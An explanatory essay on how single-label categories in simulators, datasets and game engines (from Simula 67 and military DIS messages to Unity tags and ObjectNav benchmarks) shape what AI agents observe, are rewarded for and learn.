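# Single-label ontologies in simulators and what agents learn from them

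## What a single-label ontology is and how it reaches an agent

A single-label ontology is a fixed list of categories, each with its own rules, in which every item gets exactly one category. Simulators, game engines and machine learning datasets usually work this way. For example, an object in a simulated kitchen is a chair or a table, a photograph shows a laptop or a notebook, and an item on the floor is rubbish or it isn't. People sort things more loosely; they disagree about borderline items, and the same person may put one item in two categories on the same afternoon. When an AI system is trained or tested with a single-label ontology, the label given to a borderline item can carry over into how the system behaves.

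Suppose a low wooden stool stands beside an armchair, and its owner uses it only to hold a lamp and a cup of tea. Some visitors would call it a stool and others a side table, and both would be right. A simulator that includes this object needs an entry for it, which comes from the simulator's ontology. An ontology is the list of categories a system has for the things in its world, here perhaps Stool, SideTable and Armchair, together with the rules for each, such as that a cup can rest on a SideTable. An annotation is any category or judgement that a person or a model attaches to an item, such as "Stool" for this object. An annotation becomes ground truth once a benchmark or a training process treats it as the correct answer.

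An agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Its environment is the simulated world it acts in, including the rules and scoring. Many environments return a number called a reward after each action, and training pushes the agent to maximize reward over time. Many also have a success test, a rule that decides whether an episode (one attempt, from start to finish) counts as solved.

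In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) study classification in medicine, government and working life. Ideally, they write, a classification scheme follows consistent principles, has mutually exclusive categories and covers everything in its domain. None of the working systems they had examined met these conditions, and they doubted that any could. People get by with workarounds. A librarian moves the bestsellers to a separate shelf without reclassifying them, and a building inspector overlooks a small deviation from the code. Software leaves less room for this. If a program stores an object's category in a field that holds one value, the object has only one category, and the agent can't persuade anyone to make an exception.

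### Four routes from the category to the agent

It is easiest to see where a category can enter an environment by looking at the standard formal model. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which also presents a software library for building environments, defines this model as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O, \mu)$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward function $R(s,a,s')$ scores that step. The observation function $O$ determines which of the possible observations $\Omega$ the agent receives, and $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states.

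The ontology's categories reach the agent only indirectly, by four routes: what the agent observes ($O$), which actions the world allows ($A$ and $T$), how the environment computes success or reward ($R$), and which ambiguous cases the designers removed beforehand (which shapes $\mu$).

An agent can get an object's label most directly through observation. AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms from the research institute Ai2, assigns each object one type, which an agent's control program can read in the object's metadata. If a designer had entered the stool beside the armchair as a Footstool, the program would read "Footstool" and find no record that half the visitors called it a side table. An agent that works from camera images alone does not receive the label, but the category can still affect it through the rules for actions and scoring.

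In AI2-THOR, an object's type decides which actions work on it. Ai2's *Actionable Properties*, a table for an older version of the simulator, lists SideTable and Ottoman as receptacles, which are objects that can hold other objects, but not Footstool. So the agent can put a cup on the ottoman but not on the footstool. It can only drop the cup from above the footstool, since dropping needs no receptacle. The agent therefore can't use the stool in the simulator as its owner does every day, whatever it has learned about stools. Simulators differ a good deal in what their objects can do. *A Survey of Embodied AI* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared nine of them and found some whose objects could do little more than collide and others whose objects could change state, as when an apple is sliced.

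In the text game ALFWorld, an agent does household chores by issuing commands from a fixed set of templates (go to, open, take, move, heat and so on). According to *PACE* (2026), a command the game does not accept gets the reply "Nothing happens." and still uses up a step. The agent cannot tell from this reply whether the command was foolish or was sensible but forbidden by the object's category, so in training it has the same reason to give up both kinds of command.

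Scoring can penalize an agent for treating the stool as a table, even where the agent is free to use it as one. In object-goal navigation, or ObjectNav, an agent has to find an object of a named category in a building it has not seen before. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists the 21 goal categories of one such contest, the Habitat 2020 Challenge, and "stool" and "table" are separate entries. An agent looking for a table fails if it stops at the owner's stool with the tea on it, unless an object annotated "table" is also within a metre.

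*Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) gives an example from ALFRED, the benchmark of household tasks behind ALFWorld. An agent told to put a glass vase on a table chose a wine bottle instead, reasoning that "a wine bottle can double as a vase". The verifier, a component that checks the agent's choices, faulted this one because the object did not match the instruction. That verdict is reasonable if the room had a vase and the person wanted it, but a check on object class would give the same verdict in a house with no vase, where the bottle already has flowers in it.

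Such a mismatch in a test makes the measurement less accurate, because a good agent gets a bad score. In training, it makes the agent itself worse, because the agent learns to follow the label convention and leave stools alone when someone asks for a table.

Designers can also avoid the dispute by leaving out the disputed categories. The organisers of the Habitat challenge started from 40 annotated categories and dropped those that were "not visually well-defined", including doorways and windows. This keeps disputed labels from affecting the scores, but it also means that no episode sends an agent to look for anything in the dropped categories. The results therefore contain no evidence about what the agent would do if someone asked it to. Sometimes there are too many doubtful cases to drop. ImageNet-1k contains more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Kisel,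 Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of the images in its validation set, the part researchers use for scoring, show objects from more than one class. They think this is probably too large a share to remove.

### Wrong labels, double names and true ambiguity

People who complain about a label may mean that it is wrong or missing, that the scheme has two names for one thing, or that the item itself is ambiguous, and these problems need different fixes.

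ImageNet-1k has many labels that are plainly wrong and should be corrected. Its class "tiger cat" is for striped domestic cats, but many of its photographs show tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran a vision model over the training images of that class, and it classified 23.8% of them as tigers, which they take as an estimate of the true share. An expert they hired found only one black-footed ferret among the validation images for "black-footed ferret". Labels can also be missing. One photograph in the class "computer mouse" contains objects from at least eleven other classes and has a label for none of them.

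*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) describes a case of wrong labels involving agents. ALFWorld can put several receptacles, such as a countertop and a coffee machine, at one location. The builder of a set of test records had mapped the agent's location to only one of them, so a label could be the coffee machine when the game's text placed the agent at the countertop. On 303 test records with such a label, four models each gave the receptacle named in the text between 297 and 301 times. A strict comparison with the label would have counted nearly all of those answers as errors. A later set of records uses labels that can hold several receptacles.

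Having two classes for the same kind of object is a milder problem. ImageNet-1k separates "laptop" from "notebook", although people now use the words interchangeably. The same vision model labeled 35.8% of the photographs in the laptop class "laptop" and 44.6% "notebook". Nobody disputes what these pictures show, so merging the two classes would fix the problem, as would a scoring rule that ignores swaps between them.

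An agent needs a glossary when different names for an object haven't been merged into one label. *EfficientSkill* (2026) includes one in a file of instructions for an agent in ALFWorld. In this list, "table" in a task may mean the game's diningtable, sidetable, desk or coffeetable, in that order, and "nightstand" may mean sidetable and then diningtable. With a 656-word file containing this list and a search order, the agent reached 93.6% accuracy on the test tasks. Much of what an agent learns from the list is ALFWorld's vocabulary, which would be of little use in a real home.

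Visitors name the stool beside the armchair differently even though everyone can see it and knows both words, because one goes by shape and another by use. Researchers call this human label variation, meaning disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differing views rather than carelessness. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) gives figures from ManyNames, a dataset in which annotators named 25,000 objects in photographs in their own words. With about 35 answers per object, more than 90% of the objects got more than one name, and the average was 5.7. That overstates true ambiguity, since some of those names will be synonyms or more general words for the same thing, as with "sofa" and "couch" or "dog" and "animal". Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that each object has one natural label.

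Counting disagreements does not show what kind of problem caused them. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement in language tasks, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace disagreement to the data, the task design and the annotators themselves. They cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time, so some disagreement is noise. Careful rechecking doesn't always settle the correct label either. About 57% of ImageNet's validation images had been rechecked by more than one study when Kisel and colleagues compared the results, and the studies agreed on the label for only 33% of the full validation set.

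A majority vote is the usual way to reduce many answers to one. It works well against carelessness, because careful annotators outvote the careless one. But in the case of the stool, it also discards every "side table" answer.

### How a majority label imposes a value

Ten people look at an old magazine on the floor. Six call it rubbish and four would keep it. A cleaning agent can discard it or leave it. Discarding scores +1 if the magazine is rubbish and −10 if someone wanted it, and leaving it scores 0. If the ten answers are a fair guide to what the magazine's owner wants, the expected value of discarding is

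$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 0.6 - 4 = -3.4$$

and the agent should leave the magazine alone. Now suppose the designers take a vote first. The magazine's label becomes "rubbish", the −10 can no longer occur for it, and the agent sees +1 every time it discards. It learns to discard.

To measure the distortion, let $p$ be the share of people who call an item rubbish, $g$ the gain from removing rubbish and $L$ the loss from destroying something wanted. Discarding is worthwhile when $pg > (1-p)L$, that is, when $p > L/(g+L)$. With the numbers above, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% agreement. A majority label sets it at 50%, which is correct only if $L = g$, meaning that throwing out somebody's keepsake is no worse than leaving a sweet wrapper on the floor. The designers chose a penalty of −10, but the majority label makes the agent act as if it were −1. An imposed value is a ranking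 of outcomes or errors that gets into behaviour through the category scheme without anyone stating it. A soft label, which keeps the proportions, would have preserved the −3.4, as would a perspectivist dataset, which keeps each person's answer.

A poll of ten people seems beside the point where the agent can find out what the magazine's owner wants. What counts as trash "depends on the owner's perspective", according to *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), and the trash-collecting robot it describes signals that it is available and reads people's responses. In its tidying tasks, *RobotAgentBench* (2026) supplies the answer in advance through a household memory that specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. Each item still has one correct place, but that place depends on the household rather than a general vote,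 which leaves open what the agent should do when household members disagree.

### Who chooses the categories

Bowker and Star argue that classification always has moral consequences, because each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and dangerous, but not inherently bad. Their clearest example is American immigration policy, where officials classified some races and classes as desirable, and the resulting quotas favoured affluent people from northern and western Europe over Africans and South Americans. Far less is at stake in labelling a footstool, and most label conventions in a simulator harm nobody, but they work the same way. Someone decides where a boundary lies, that decision settles every later case, and the people affected seldom know that anyone made it.

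In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied who decides how data is labelled. They did several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and 24 interviews there and elsewhere in the industry. Annotators mostly applied categories that the client had set. Doubts went from annotator to reviewer, team leader, quality analyst and then the client, who had the final say. One client of the Sofia company wanted each face labelled with a sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities. The annotators found this easy, and the project manager could not remember anyone asking him about it.

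A team in Buenos Aires had the unusual job of inventing its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. The team soon asked whether an SUV is a car and whether ambulances need their own class. Its quality analyst explained that they tried to guess what the client would value most.

Miceli and colleagues picked companies with clear hierarchies because decisions would be easier to trace there, so the study is weaker evidence about crowdsourcing platforms. Still, it makes agreement between annotators harder to interpret, because ten people may give an object the same label either because they see it the same way or because they read the same instructions.

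### The case for one label

Single labels are fast to apply, which matters because annotation companies compete on price, and price depends on speed and uniformity. The annotators whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed also found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer classes, and the researchers say they do not consider standardisation harmful in itself.

Shared formats matter as much. Bowker and Star point out that nobody can build a modern housing development without standard sizes for timber and screws. Medieval cathedral builders used local measures, and many of their cathedrals fell down. Towers and colleagues similarly argue that without a common interface for environments, researchers struggle to compare their work or build on one another's. By convention, their library also gives an environment a new version number whenever its behaviour changes, so that a score always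 refers to a known set of rules.

Single labels also make evaluations easier to repeat. Batra and colleagues formed their working group because researchers were interpreting ObjectNav inconsistently, and small differences in what counted as success could change the results. With one correct answer per item, two laboratories that run the same agent on the same episodes can at least agree on what counts as a success. But errors become hard to fix. Any change to ImageNet-1k's validation images or labels makes new results incomparable with old ones, which is a reason to leave even known errors in place. Kisel and colleagues still favour correcting the validation set.

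## One class, one side, one tag: Simula 67, military simulation and Unity

Long before anyone trained an agent in a simulation, programmers were giving each simulated object a single fixed type for practical reasons. The practice goes back to Simula 67, a programming language from Oslo. It also appears in the messages that connect military simulators and in the tags of Unity, a game engine that people now also use to train agents.

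### Simula 67 and the toll booth

Kristen Nygaard and Ole-Johan Dahl developed Simula in the 1960s at the Norwegian Computing Center as a language for describing and simulating systems such as airports and factories. Its second version, Simula 67, introduced classes of objects, which most programmers still use. A class defines the data that a kind of object holds and the actions it can carry out. An object is one instance of a class, such as a particular truck.

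In *The Development of the SIMULA Languages*, Nygaard and Dahl (1978) recall that an early version of Simula, in 1963, divided everything in a model into active stations and passive customers. In an airport, the check-in counter was a station that served each passenger and sent them on. But they noticed that they could just as well describe active passengers who seized passive clerks, or passengers who were active while walking and passive at the counter. They also found systems, such as an epidemic, that didn't fit a network of stations at all. In 1964 they replaced both categories with a single one, the process, for clerks and passengers alike.

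Processes often had a lot in common, though, and a programmer had to declare each kind separately and repeat the common part. Nygaard and Dahl were thinking about a toll booth on a bridge, with a queue of trucks and buses. Each vehicle in the queue needs a record of which vehicle is ahead of it and which is behind. This record has the same form for trucks and buses, however much they differ otherwise.

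Their solution, in December 1966, was prefixing, which programmers now call inheritance. The programmer writes the common part once, as a class called link, and then puts that name in front of the declaration of any class that needs it. With a few invented attributes, the toll booth looks like this:

```
class link;       begin ref(link) successor, predecessor; end;
link class car;   begin real weight; end;
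car class truck;  begin real load; end;
car class bus;    begin integer seats; end;
```

When the program creates a truck, it makes one object with three layers. The link layer holds the truck's place in the queue, the car layer its weight and the truck layer its load. Any procedure for links or cars therefore works on trucks as well. The link layer has room for one successor and one predecessor, so a vehicle can stand in only one queue at a time. Nygaard and Dahl's phrase "one set at a time" refers only to this limit, not to how many classes a vehicle has. A truck belongs to the truck, car and link classes at once, but these classes form a chain, so choosing "truck" determines the other two.

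Nygaard and Dahl joined an object's layers permanently, which kept the compiler simple and made attributes safe to use. If a variable T may refer only to trucks, the compiler can check before the program runs that T.load is valid, because every truck has a load. If an object could lose its truck layer during the simulation, T might refer to something with no load even though the program had passed the check.

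Suppose the owner of a bus takes out the seats and uses it to move furniture. The staff at the toll booth might disagree about whether it is a bus or a truck, but the program has to assign it one class. If the conversion happens during the simulation, the program can't turn the bus into a truck. It has to create a new truck, copy over whatever still applies and put it in the bus's place in the queue.

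The choice of class matters because other parts of a model act on it. *The Birth of Object Orientation* (Dahl, 2001) gives a fragment of a traffic simulation in which a police process inspects other processes. If an inspected process is a Car going faster than 50 inside the city, the police process cuts its speed to 50 and issues a fine. A motorcycle in a separate class could go at any speed without being slowed or fined. Simula 67 also has virtual procedures, which a general class leaves for its subclasses to define. The class Car could have a toll procedure with one version for trucks and another for buses, and the furniture van would be charged the toll for its class.

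Having to choose also has advantages. Nygaard and Dahl wanted Simula to force researchers to consider every relevant aspect of a system, and they report that many users found writing the program more reliably useful than running it. Deciding what the parts of a system were had taught them how it worked.

Dahl notes that some later languages, including ZetaLisp and C++, let a class have several parents. A programmer could then declare a class with both truck and bus as parents and use it for the furniture van. But the programmer still has to foresee the combination, and a C++ object can't change its class after it is created.

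### A tank in 64 bits

A class in Simula only has to make sense within one program, but different organisations write military simulators and then connect them for joint exercises. Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) is a standard for the messages these simulators exchange. Each simulator sends entity state messages about the vehicles and people it controls, and the other simulators use these to draw them on their own screens. The aim, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Policy for UK enumerations for distributed simulation* (2021), is for every linked simulation to show the same 3D models at any given time. Otherwise, one crew might see a tank where another sees an ambulance.

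Each message includes an entity type record, which consists of seven numbers. McGregor (1998) describes the fields in *EntityType.java*, a program file that implements the record. *Entity Type and Semantics*, a guide from the open-source DIS project Open-DIS, works through the values for an American M1A2 tank.

| Field | Bits | Meaning | Value for an M1A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 8 | Platform (such as a vehicle), munition, life form and so on | 1, platform |
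| Domain | 8 | Where it operates | 1, land |
| Country | 16 | Country of design | 225, United States |
| Category | 8 | Main category within that kind and domain | 1, tank |
| Subcategory | 8 | Narrower group | 1, M1 Abrams |
| Specific | 8 | Exact model | 6, M1A2 |
| Extra | 8 | Any further detail | 0, not in use |

The fields add up to 64 bits. The numbers are arbitrary, so they work only if everyone looks them up in the same list, which the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO) maintains. A British project that needs a new entry sends a spreadsheet to an office in the Ministry of Defence. A military expert checks that the entry reflects the real equipment, the office gives technical approval, and a suitable request then goes to SISO for its own review. This procedure is more careful than that of most annotation projects, and it works well for tanks because hardly anyone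 disputes which model a tank is.

Even so, some vehicles fit the fields badly. JDBE's *DIS Data Dictionary* has six domains for platforms: land, air, surface (meaning ships), subsurface, space and other. An amphibious vehicle has to go under one of them, even though it travels on both land and water.

In practice, no simulator implements the whole list, which causes further problems. A tank simulator may discard a message about a ship. Open-DIS also describes a simulator that can show the BMP-1, an old Soviet infantry fighting vehicle, but not its successor, the BMP-3. A gateway, a program that translates messages between simulators, can relabel each BMP-3 as a BMP-1. The vehicle then appears on the screen, but a crew that fires at it may be puzzled when the weapon has no effect.

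An instructor scoring that exercise might mark the crew down for using a weapon that was right for the vehicle on their screen. An agent in training would be worse off, because it could learn that the weapon does not work against BMP-1s and keep acting on that after the exercise.

Falling back on a broader category is sometimes safer. The Web3D Consortium's *Package org.web3d.x3d.jsail.DIS* includes a table that matches entity types to 3D models, and a zero in any field matches every value of that field. A designer can therefore set one generic model for all American tanks and add exact models only where the difference matters.

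### Friendly, opposing or neutral

An M1A2 keeps country code 225 no matter who drives it, because that field records where the design comes from. A separate field in the message, the Force ID, records which side the tank fights on. JDBE lists four values for the original form of this field: 0 for Other, 1 for Friendly, 2 for Opposing and 3 for Neutral. Keeping the two fields separate is good design, because if an opposing force captures the tank, only the Force ID needs to change.

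The Naval Postgraduate School's *Enum Class ForceID*, part of a software library for a later version of DIS, has 31 values: Other, and ten each of Friendly, Opposing and Neutral. The 8-bit field could hold 256 values, so storage doesn't limit the list to 31.

Even with the longer list, the label doesn't account for the fact that whether a force is friendly depends on which side you are on. Everyone in the exercise receives the same number for a vehicle, so the people playing the opposing force see their own tanks labelled "Opposing". When there are several factions, the number also doesn't show whether Opposing 2 and Opposing 3 are allies or are fighting each other. Among 31 forces there are 31 × 30 = 930 attitudes of one force towards another, and a single number per vehicle can't express them. A simulator that needs to know who would fight whom has to keep its own table.

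A patrol approaching a farmer beside a road may not know whose side he is on. The format can handle this if the scenario's writer gives the farmer a Force ID and has the simulator hide it from the soldiers, who then face the same uncertainty as a real patrol.

The farmer is harder to represent if he has no settled allegiance to hide. He may sell food to both armies, and one ally in the exercise may regard him as neutral while the other regards him as hostile. The list has no value for "unknown" or "disputed". "Neutral" is a definite answer, and "Other" could mean almost anything. The message can also carry only one ally's view. A change of sides is easier to represent, since a later message can carry a new Force ID, but the farmer then switches completely between one message and the next, with no period of wavering.

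The entity type can also carry a judgement about people. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Enum Class LifeFormCategoriesAfghanistan* lists 13 categories for people in Afghanistan, including Afghan National Army, Press, Red Crescent, Civilian and Terrorist Combatant. Since Force ID is a separate field, a designer can describe a civilian on the opposing side. But a man who farms by day and fights at night has to be labelled either a Civilian or a Terrorist Combatant, and "Terrorist Combatant" is a term that comes from one side in the war.

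The words make no difference to the computer, because messages contain only the number. The school's library, for example, names the constant for the Afghan National Police REMOVE_ENTITY_RELIABLE, evidently by mistake, without changing the number sent. DIS leaves much of what a simulator does with that number to the simulator's designers. Suppose one of them trains an automated gunner with a reward for hitting anyone whose Force ID is 2 and a penalty for hitting anyone else. The Force ID that the scenario writer gives the farmer then determines whether the gunner is rewarded or penalized for shooting him. This is an inference from the message format and an imagined reward, but it shows how the designer and the scenario writer, without ever meeting, could together impose a value that neither chose.

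### Unity's single tag

Unity is a game engine, a set of tools for building games and other simulated worlds. Everything in a Unity scene, from a character to a camera, is a GameObject. According to *Tags*, a page of Unity's manual, a tag is a word that a developer attaches to a GameObject so that scripts can find it. Each GameObject can have only one tag. In the manual's examples, "Player" is for characters that the player controls and "Enemy" is for characters that the player doesn't control. These are only illustrations, and a developer can add a "Shopkeeper" tag in a few seconds for characters that the "Enemy" description would otherwise cover.

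The one-tag limit is more awkward when an object needs two tags. Many games have a treasure chest that is really a monster. A script for collecting treasure may look for the tag "Collectable" and a script for fighting may look for "Enemy", but the chest can have only one of them. Unity also uses the same slot for technical purposes. Its built-in tag "EditorOnly" marks objects that Unity leaves out of the finished game. A developer who puts that tag on a test monster has to remove "Enemy", although the two tags don't contradict each other.

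Developers can easily get around this, for example by storing the extra information in a script. The single tag matters more when it is all an agent receives.

### How a tag becomes an observation

ML-Agents is Unity's toolkit for reinforcement learning, which trains agents using rewards. An agent can observe its surroundings through a camera or through a ray sensor, which casts straight lines into the scene and reports what they hit. The developer gives the sensor a list of tags to detect. In the WallJump example from Unity's guide *Agents*, the tags are "wall", "goal" and "block".

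Unity's *Struct RayPerceptionOutput.RayOutput* describes the row of numbers that each ray produces. The first numbers are a one-hot encoding of the tag, with a 1 for the tag of the object the ray hit and a 0 for every other tag on the list. The next number is 1 if the ray hit nothing and 0 otherwise. The last is the distance to the object as a fraction of the ray's length, or 1 if there was no object.

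Take a sensor with one ray pointing forward and one to each side. The forward ray hits a block at 40% of its length, one side ray hits a wall at 80%, and the other hits nothing. With the tags in the order wall, goal, block, the agent receives

$$(\underbrace{0,\,0,\,1,\,0,\,0.4}_{\text{block ahead}},\ \underbrace{1,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,0.8}_{\text{wall to one side}},\ \underbrace{0,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,1}_{\text{nothing}})$$

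This matches the guide's formula for observation length, which is the number of time steps × (1 + 2 × rays per direction) × (number of tags + 2), here 1 × 3 × 5 = 15.

If the forward ray hit an object whose tag was not on the list, the ray's numbers would be (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.4). The agent could tell that something was there but not what it was. A heavy crate and an empty cardboard box that both had the tag "block" would give identical numbers at the same distance. An agent with no other information has to treat them alike, because the same observation gives the same action probabilities. An agent with a memory might still learn to tell them apart, for instance if the box slid when pushed and the crate did not.

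The agent never receives the word "block", so training would have gone the same way if the developer had called the tag "enemy" or "guest" from the start and changed nothing else. The agent does receive information about which objects share a tag, along with any rewards that depend on that grouping.

Developers have some reason to keep the groups broad. Three rays in each direction make seven rays in all, so each extra tag adds seven numbers to the observation. Unity advises developers to use as few rays and tags as the problem needs, since this makes learning more stable and improves performance. It also warns against changing the list of tags while the program is running. A developer who later decides that crates and boxes should have been separate has to add a tag and train the agent again.

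The agent's neural network takes decimal inputs, so the tag values don't have to be 0 or 1. ML-Agents lets developers write custom sensors. If six people in ten called an object a block and four called it a goal, a custom sensor could report 0.6 for the block tag and 0.4 for the goal tag, which would be a soft label. The standard ray sensor can't produce soft labels because it starts from a GameObject's tag, and each GameObject has only one.

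Tags can also determine reward. In GridWorld, another of Unity's examples, the episode ends when the agent touches an object tagged "goal", which gives +1, or one tagged "pit", which gives −1. The agent observes only a camera image, so the tags affect its training but aren't part of its observations.

Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot under the same rule. Six customers in ten are happy to find a parcel at the back door, and four in ten count it as lost. The front door suits everyone but is 20 steps further away, and each step costs 0.005, a penalty that Unity uses in one of its examples. Going by what customers want, and counting only the extra steps, the two doors are worth

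$$\text{back: } 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2 \qquad \text{front: } 1 - 20 \times 0.005 = 0.9$$

so the robot should walk on to the front. If the designer goes with the majority and gives the back door the tag "goal", it is worth 1, and the robot learns to leave parcels there. The majority was right that the back door is better than nothing. The tag left out how much worse it is than the front door.

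Experiments are needed to show how far real agents go wrong in this way, and Unity's documentation contains only indirect evidence. Unity reports that an example agent still learns to balance a ball without information about the ball's velocity, but noticeably less well. Unity also notes that agents with a grid sensor, which detects the contents of the squares around the agent, behave qualitatively differently from agents with rays. So changing what an agent receives changes what it learns. Neither comparison involves an object with a disputed tag, and the delivery robot example is still only a calculation.

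### Objects made of parts

Game developers objected to fixed types mainly because they kept having to rewrite their class trees, not because the types were unfair or inaccurate. *Evolve Your Hierarchy*, an article for game programmers, describes deep class trees as the usual way to represent game objects until developers began building objects from components. The role-playing game Dungeon Siege was an early example, and the Data-Oriented Design website describes the game's architecture as probably the first of this kind that a game company published.

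In *A Data-Driven Game Object System*, a talk about how that game worked, Bilas (2002) argued that there are hundreds of ways to divide game objects into classes and "They are all wrong". Each seems right until a designer asks for something that cuts across its classes. One of his sample trees, for a space game, has an EnemySpaceship class. As with the trucks and buses in Simula, such a ship can't change sides without becoming a different object. Bilas also showed a tree with several parents per class, in which a spaceship could be both Drawable and Collidable. He didn't think that would work either, because programmers would still have to rearrange the tree whenever the design changed.

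In Dungeon Siege, an object is a collection of components, each of which supplies one ability or kind of data. The game had 21 components in C++, such as attack, conversation, inventory and store, and another 148 in its own scripting language. Any object with the component called gui can go into a player's inventory, whatever else it is. A simulator built this way could give the stool with the tea on it one component for sitting and another for holding cups, without anyone having to decide whether it was really a table.

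The game still had categories. Designers built objects from templates, and each template extended a single parent, so a white chicken was a kind of base_chicken. The templates for characters included actor_good and actor_evil. But these names didn't fix a character's side permanently, as EnemySpaceship would have. One scripted component was for a spell that switched a character's alignment, and a summoned creature could take on the alignment of whoever summoned it. The drawback of this flexibility was the number of templates. Bilas had designed the system for fewer than 100, and the game ended up with more than 7,300, many of them generated by a program.

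Unity also builds its GameObjects from components, so a developer can give the treasure chest one working component for holding gold and another for biting. But the standard ray sensor reads the chest's tag and not its components, so an agent using it receives only one category for the chest, although the rest of the engine doesn't limit the chest to one.

Unreal Engine, Unity's main competitor, has a looser system called gameplay tags, which lets an object hold several tags at once. Tag names can form a hierarchy, so anything tagged Vehicle.Bus also counts as a Vehicle. The furniture van could have both Vehicle.Bus and Vehicle.Truck. But each tag is still either present or absent, so the tags can't record that six people in ten would call the van a truck. A toll booth would also still need a rule for what to charge a van with both tags.

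## Finding a named object: the ObjectNav benchmarks

Unity's ray sensor gives an agent the category of each object a ray hits. In ObjectNav, an agent searches an unfamiliar building for a named object. It usually gets a plain camera image, and the categories are part of the task and the success test instead. Several research teams have examined failed episodes, so there are figures on how often a label caused the failure.

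### The success test

Most ObjectNav tests run in Habitat, a simulator for virtual robots. Its buildings are often 3D scans of real interiors. The Matterport3D collection has 90 buildings, including homes, churches and offices, and the later HM3D collection has 216 with object labels. The agent typically moves 25 cm or turns 30 degrees per step and has 500 steps to finish.

Batra and colleagues recommended asking for a class of object ("find a chair") rather than a particular chair, because this tests recognition more generally. Any chair in the building counts if it is labelled as one. They proposed that an agent succeeds if it issues the stop command, stands somewhere its body could fit, is within about a metre of the object's surface, and has the object in view. The 2020 Habitat contest relaxed the last condition, so that an agent still succeeded if it could have seen the object by turning.

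To save computation, the organisers worked out the acceptable standing positions in advance and called them viewpoints. Let $V(g)$ be the set of viewpoints for all objects in the building with the label $g$. An agent that was sent to find $g$ and stops at position $x$ succeeds if

$$\min_{v \in V(g)} d(x, v) \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is a distance, usually the walking distance, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. In the 2022 contest, according to Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, the tolerance was 0.1 metres.

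Labels affect the result only through $V(g)$. A sofa with no label, or with the label "couch", adds no viewpoints to $V(\text{sofa})$, so an agent that stops beside it fails unless a sofa labeled "sofa" is close by.

### Which categories remained

Khanna and colleagues count 1,658 object categories in Matterport3D's annotations. The organisers of the 2020 contest cut their list from 40 categories to 21, but it still had "chair", "stool", "sofa" and "seating" as separate goals.

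"Seating" is a broader word than the other three, since every chair is something to sit on. But each object has only one label, so an agent looking for "seating" fails if it stops at an ordinary chair. This is a fault in the scheme, like ImageNet's separate classes for laptops and notebooks. A one-way rule that counts any chair as seating, without counting benches as chairs, would fix it.

A padded seat with a very low back is harder to classify, since some people would call it a stool and others a chair. Merging the two categories wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent looking for a chair could then stop at a bar stool. The list has other pairs without a clear boundary, such as "table" and "counter" or "cabinet" and "chest_of_drawers".

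The 2022 contest used six goals: bed, chair, sofa, TV, plant and toilet. Most of these are easy to tell apart, though an armchair could be called a chair or a sofa. A low rate of dispute in such a test is partly due to the designers, who had already removed most of the categories people might argue about.

### Two audits of failed episodes

*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent on the six goals in HM3D. The agent first imitated 77,000 human demonstrations and then practised with a reward for success. It found the goal in 70.4% of validation episodes, and the researchers sorted 592 of its failures by hand.

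In the largest group, 27% of failures, the agent had gone to the right kind of object but the object had no label. In another 5%, it had gone to something similar, such as an armchair when the goal was a sofa. Most of the remaining failures were unrelated to labels. In 21% the agent could not get to another floor, and in 20% it had the goal in view but didn't go to it.

Khanna and colleagues similarly audited an agent trained first in their own computer-modelled houses and then in HM3D. They sampled 100 failures. Six came from missing labels and six from confusing similar objects, again such as an armchair and a sofa. The agent's main weakness was exploration, with 33 failures. In 19 others, it stopped at something unrelated to the goal, such as a green toy instead of a plant.

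The shares of missing labels, 27% and 6%, look further apart than they are. The agent in the second audit succeeded only about 48% of the time, so its failures included many more episodes that it lost for other reasons. As a share of all episodes, missing labels cost the two agents about

$$0.27 \times 29.6\% = 8.0\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.06 \times 51.8\% = 3.1\%$$

The remaining difference may come from the small sample in the second audit, or from the labelled scenes added to HM3D between the two studies. Either way, these are annotation errors. Nobody disputes that the unlabelled sofa is a sofa, and labelling it would fix the score.

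Both audits count stopping at an armchair instead of a sofa as the agent's mistake, which is usually fair. But neither has a category for objects that different people would call by different names. If an agent looking for a sofa stopped at a wide armchair with room for two, the auditors would probably have classed the episode as confusion. Ambiguity might therefore explain some or none of that 5% or 6%.

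### People fail the test too

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, tested fourteen general-purpose AI models on 100 episodes from each of three ObjectNav benchmarks, two in HM3D and one in Matterport3D. One volunteer per benchmark, with no research background, did the same episodes through the same controls. The volunteers judged their own success rates.

| Benchmark | Within 0.1 m of a viewpoint | Within 0.25 m | Within 1 m | Within 1 m, or target in view | Volunteer's own judgement |
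|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D, version 1 | 43% | 79% | 85% | 97% | over 95% |
| HM3D, version 2 | 55% | 77% | 89% | 93% | over 95% |
| Matterport3D | 29% | 64% | 71% | 85% | over 95% |

With the original 0.1-metre tolerance, the Matterport3D volunteer failed 71 of 100 episodes while believing that nearly all had gone well. Raising the tolerance to 1 metre, without changing any labels, more than doubles the score. Much of the disagreement between the volunteers and the test was therefore about where to stand rather than how objects were labelled.

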